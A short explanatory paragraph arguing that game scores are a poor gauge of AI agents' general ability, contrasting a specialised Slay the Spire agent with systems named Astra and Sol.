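A specialised agent can excel at a game without having broader abilities. Amber Eye, for example, plays Slay the Spire far better than Astra but can't write a report. A low game score can be just as misleading. Sol received one when it could already solve open problems in mathematics.
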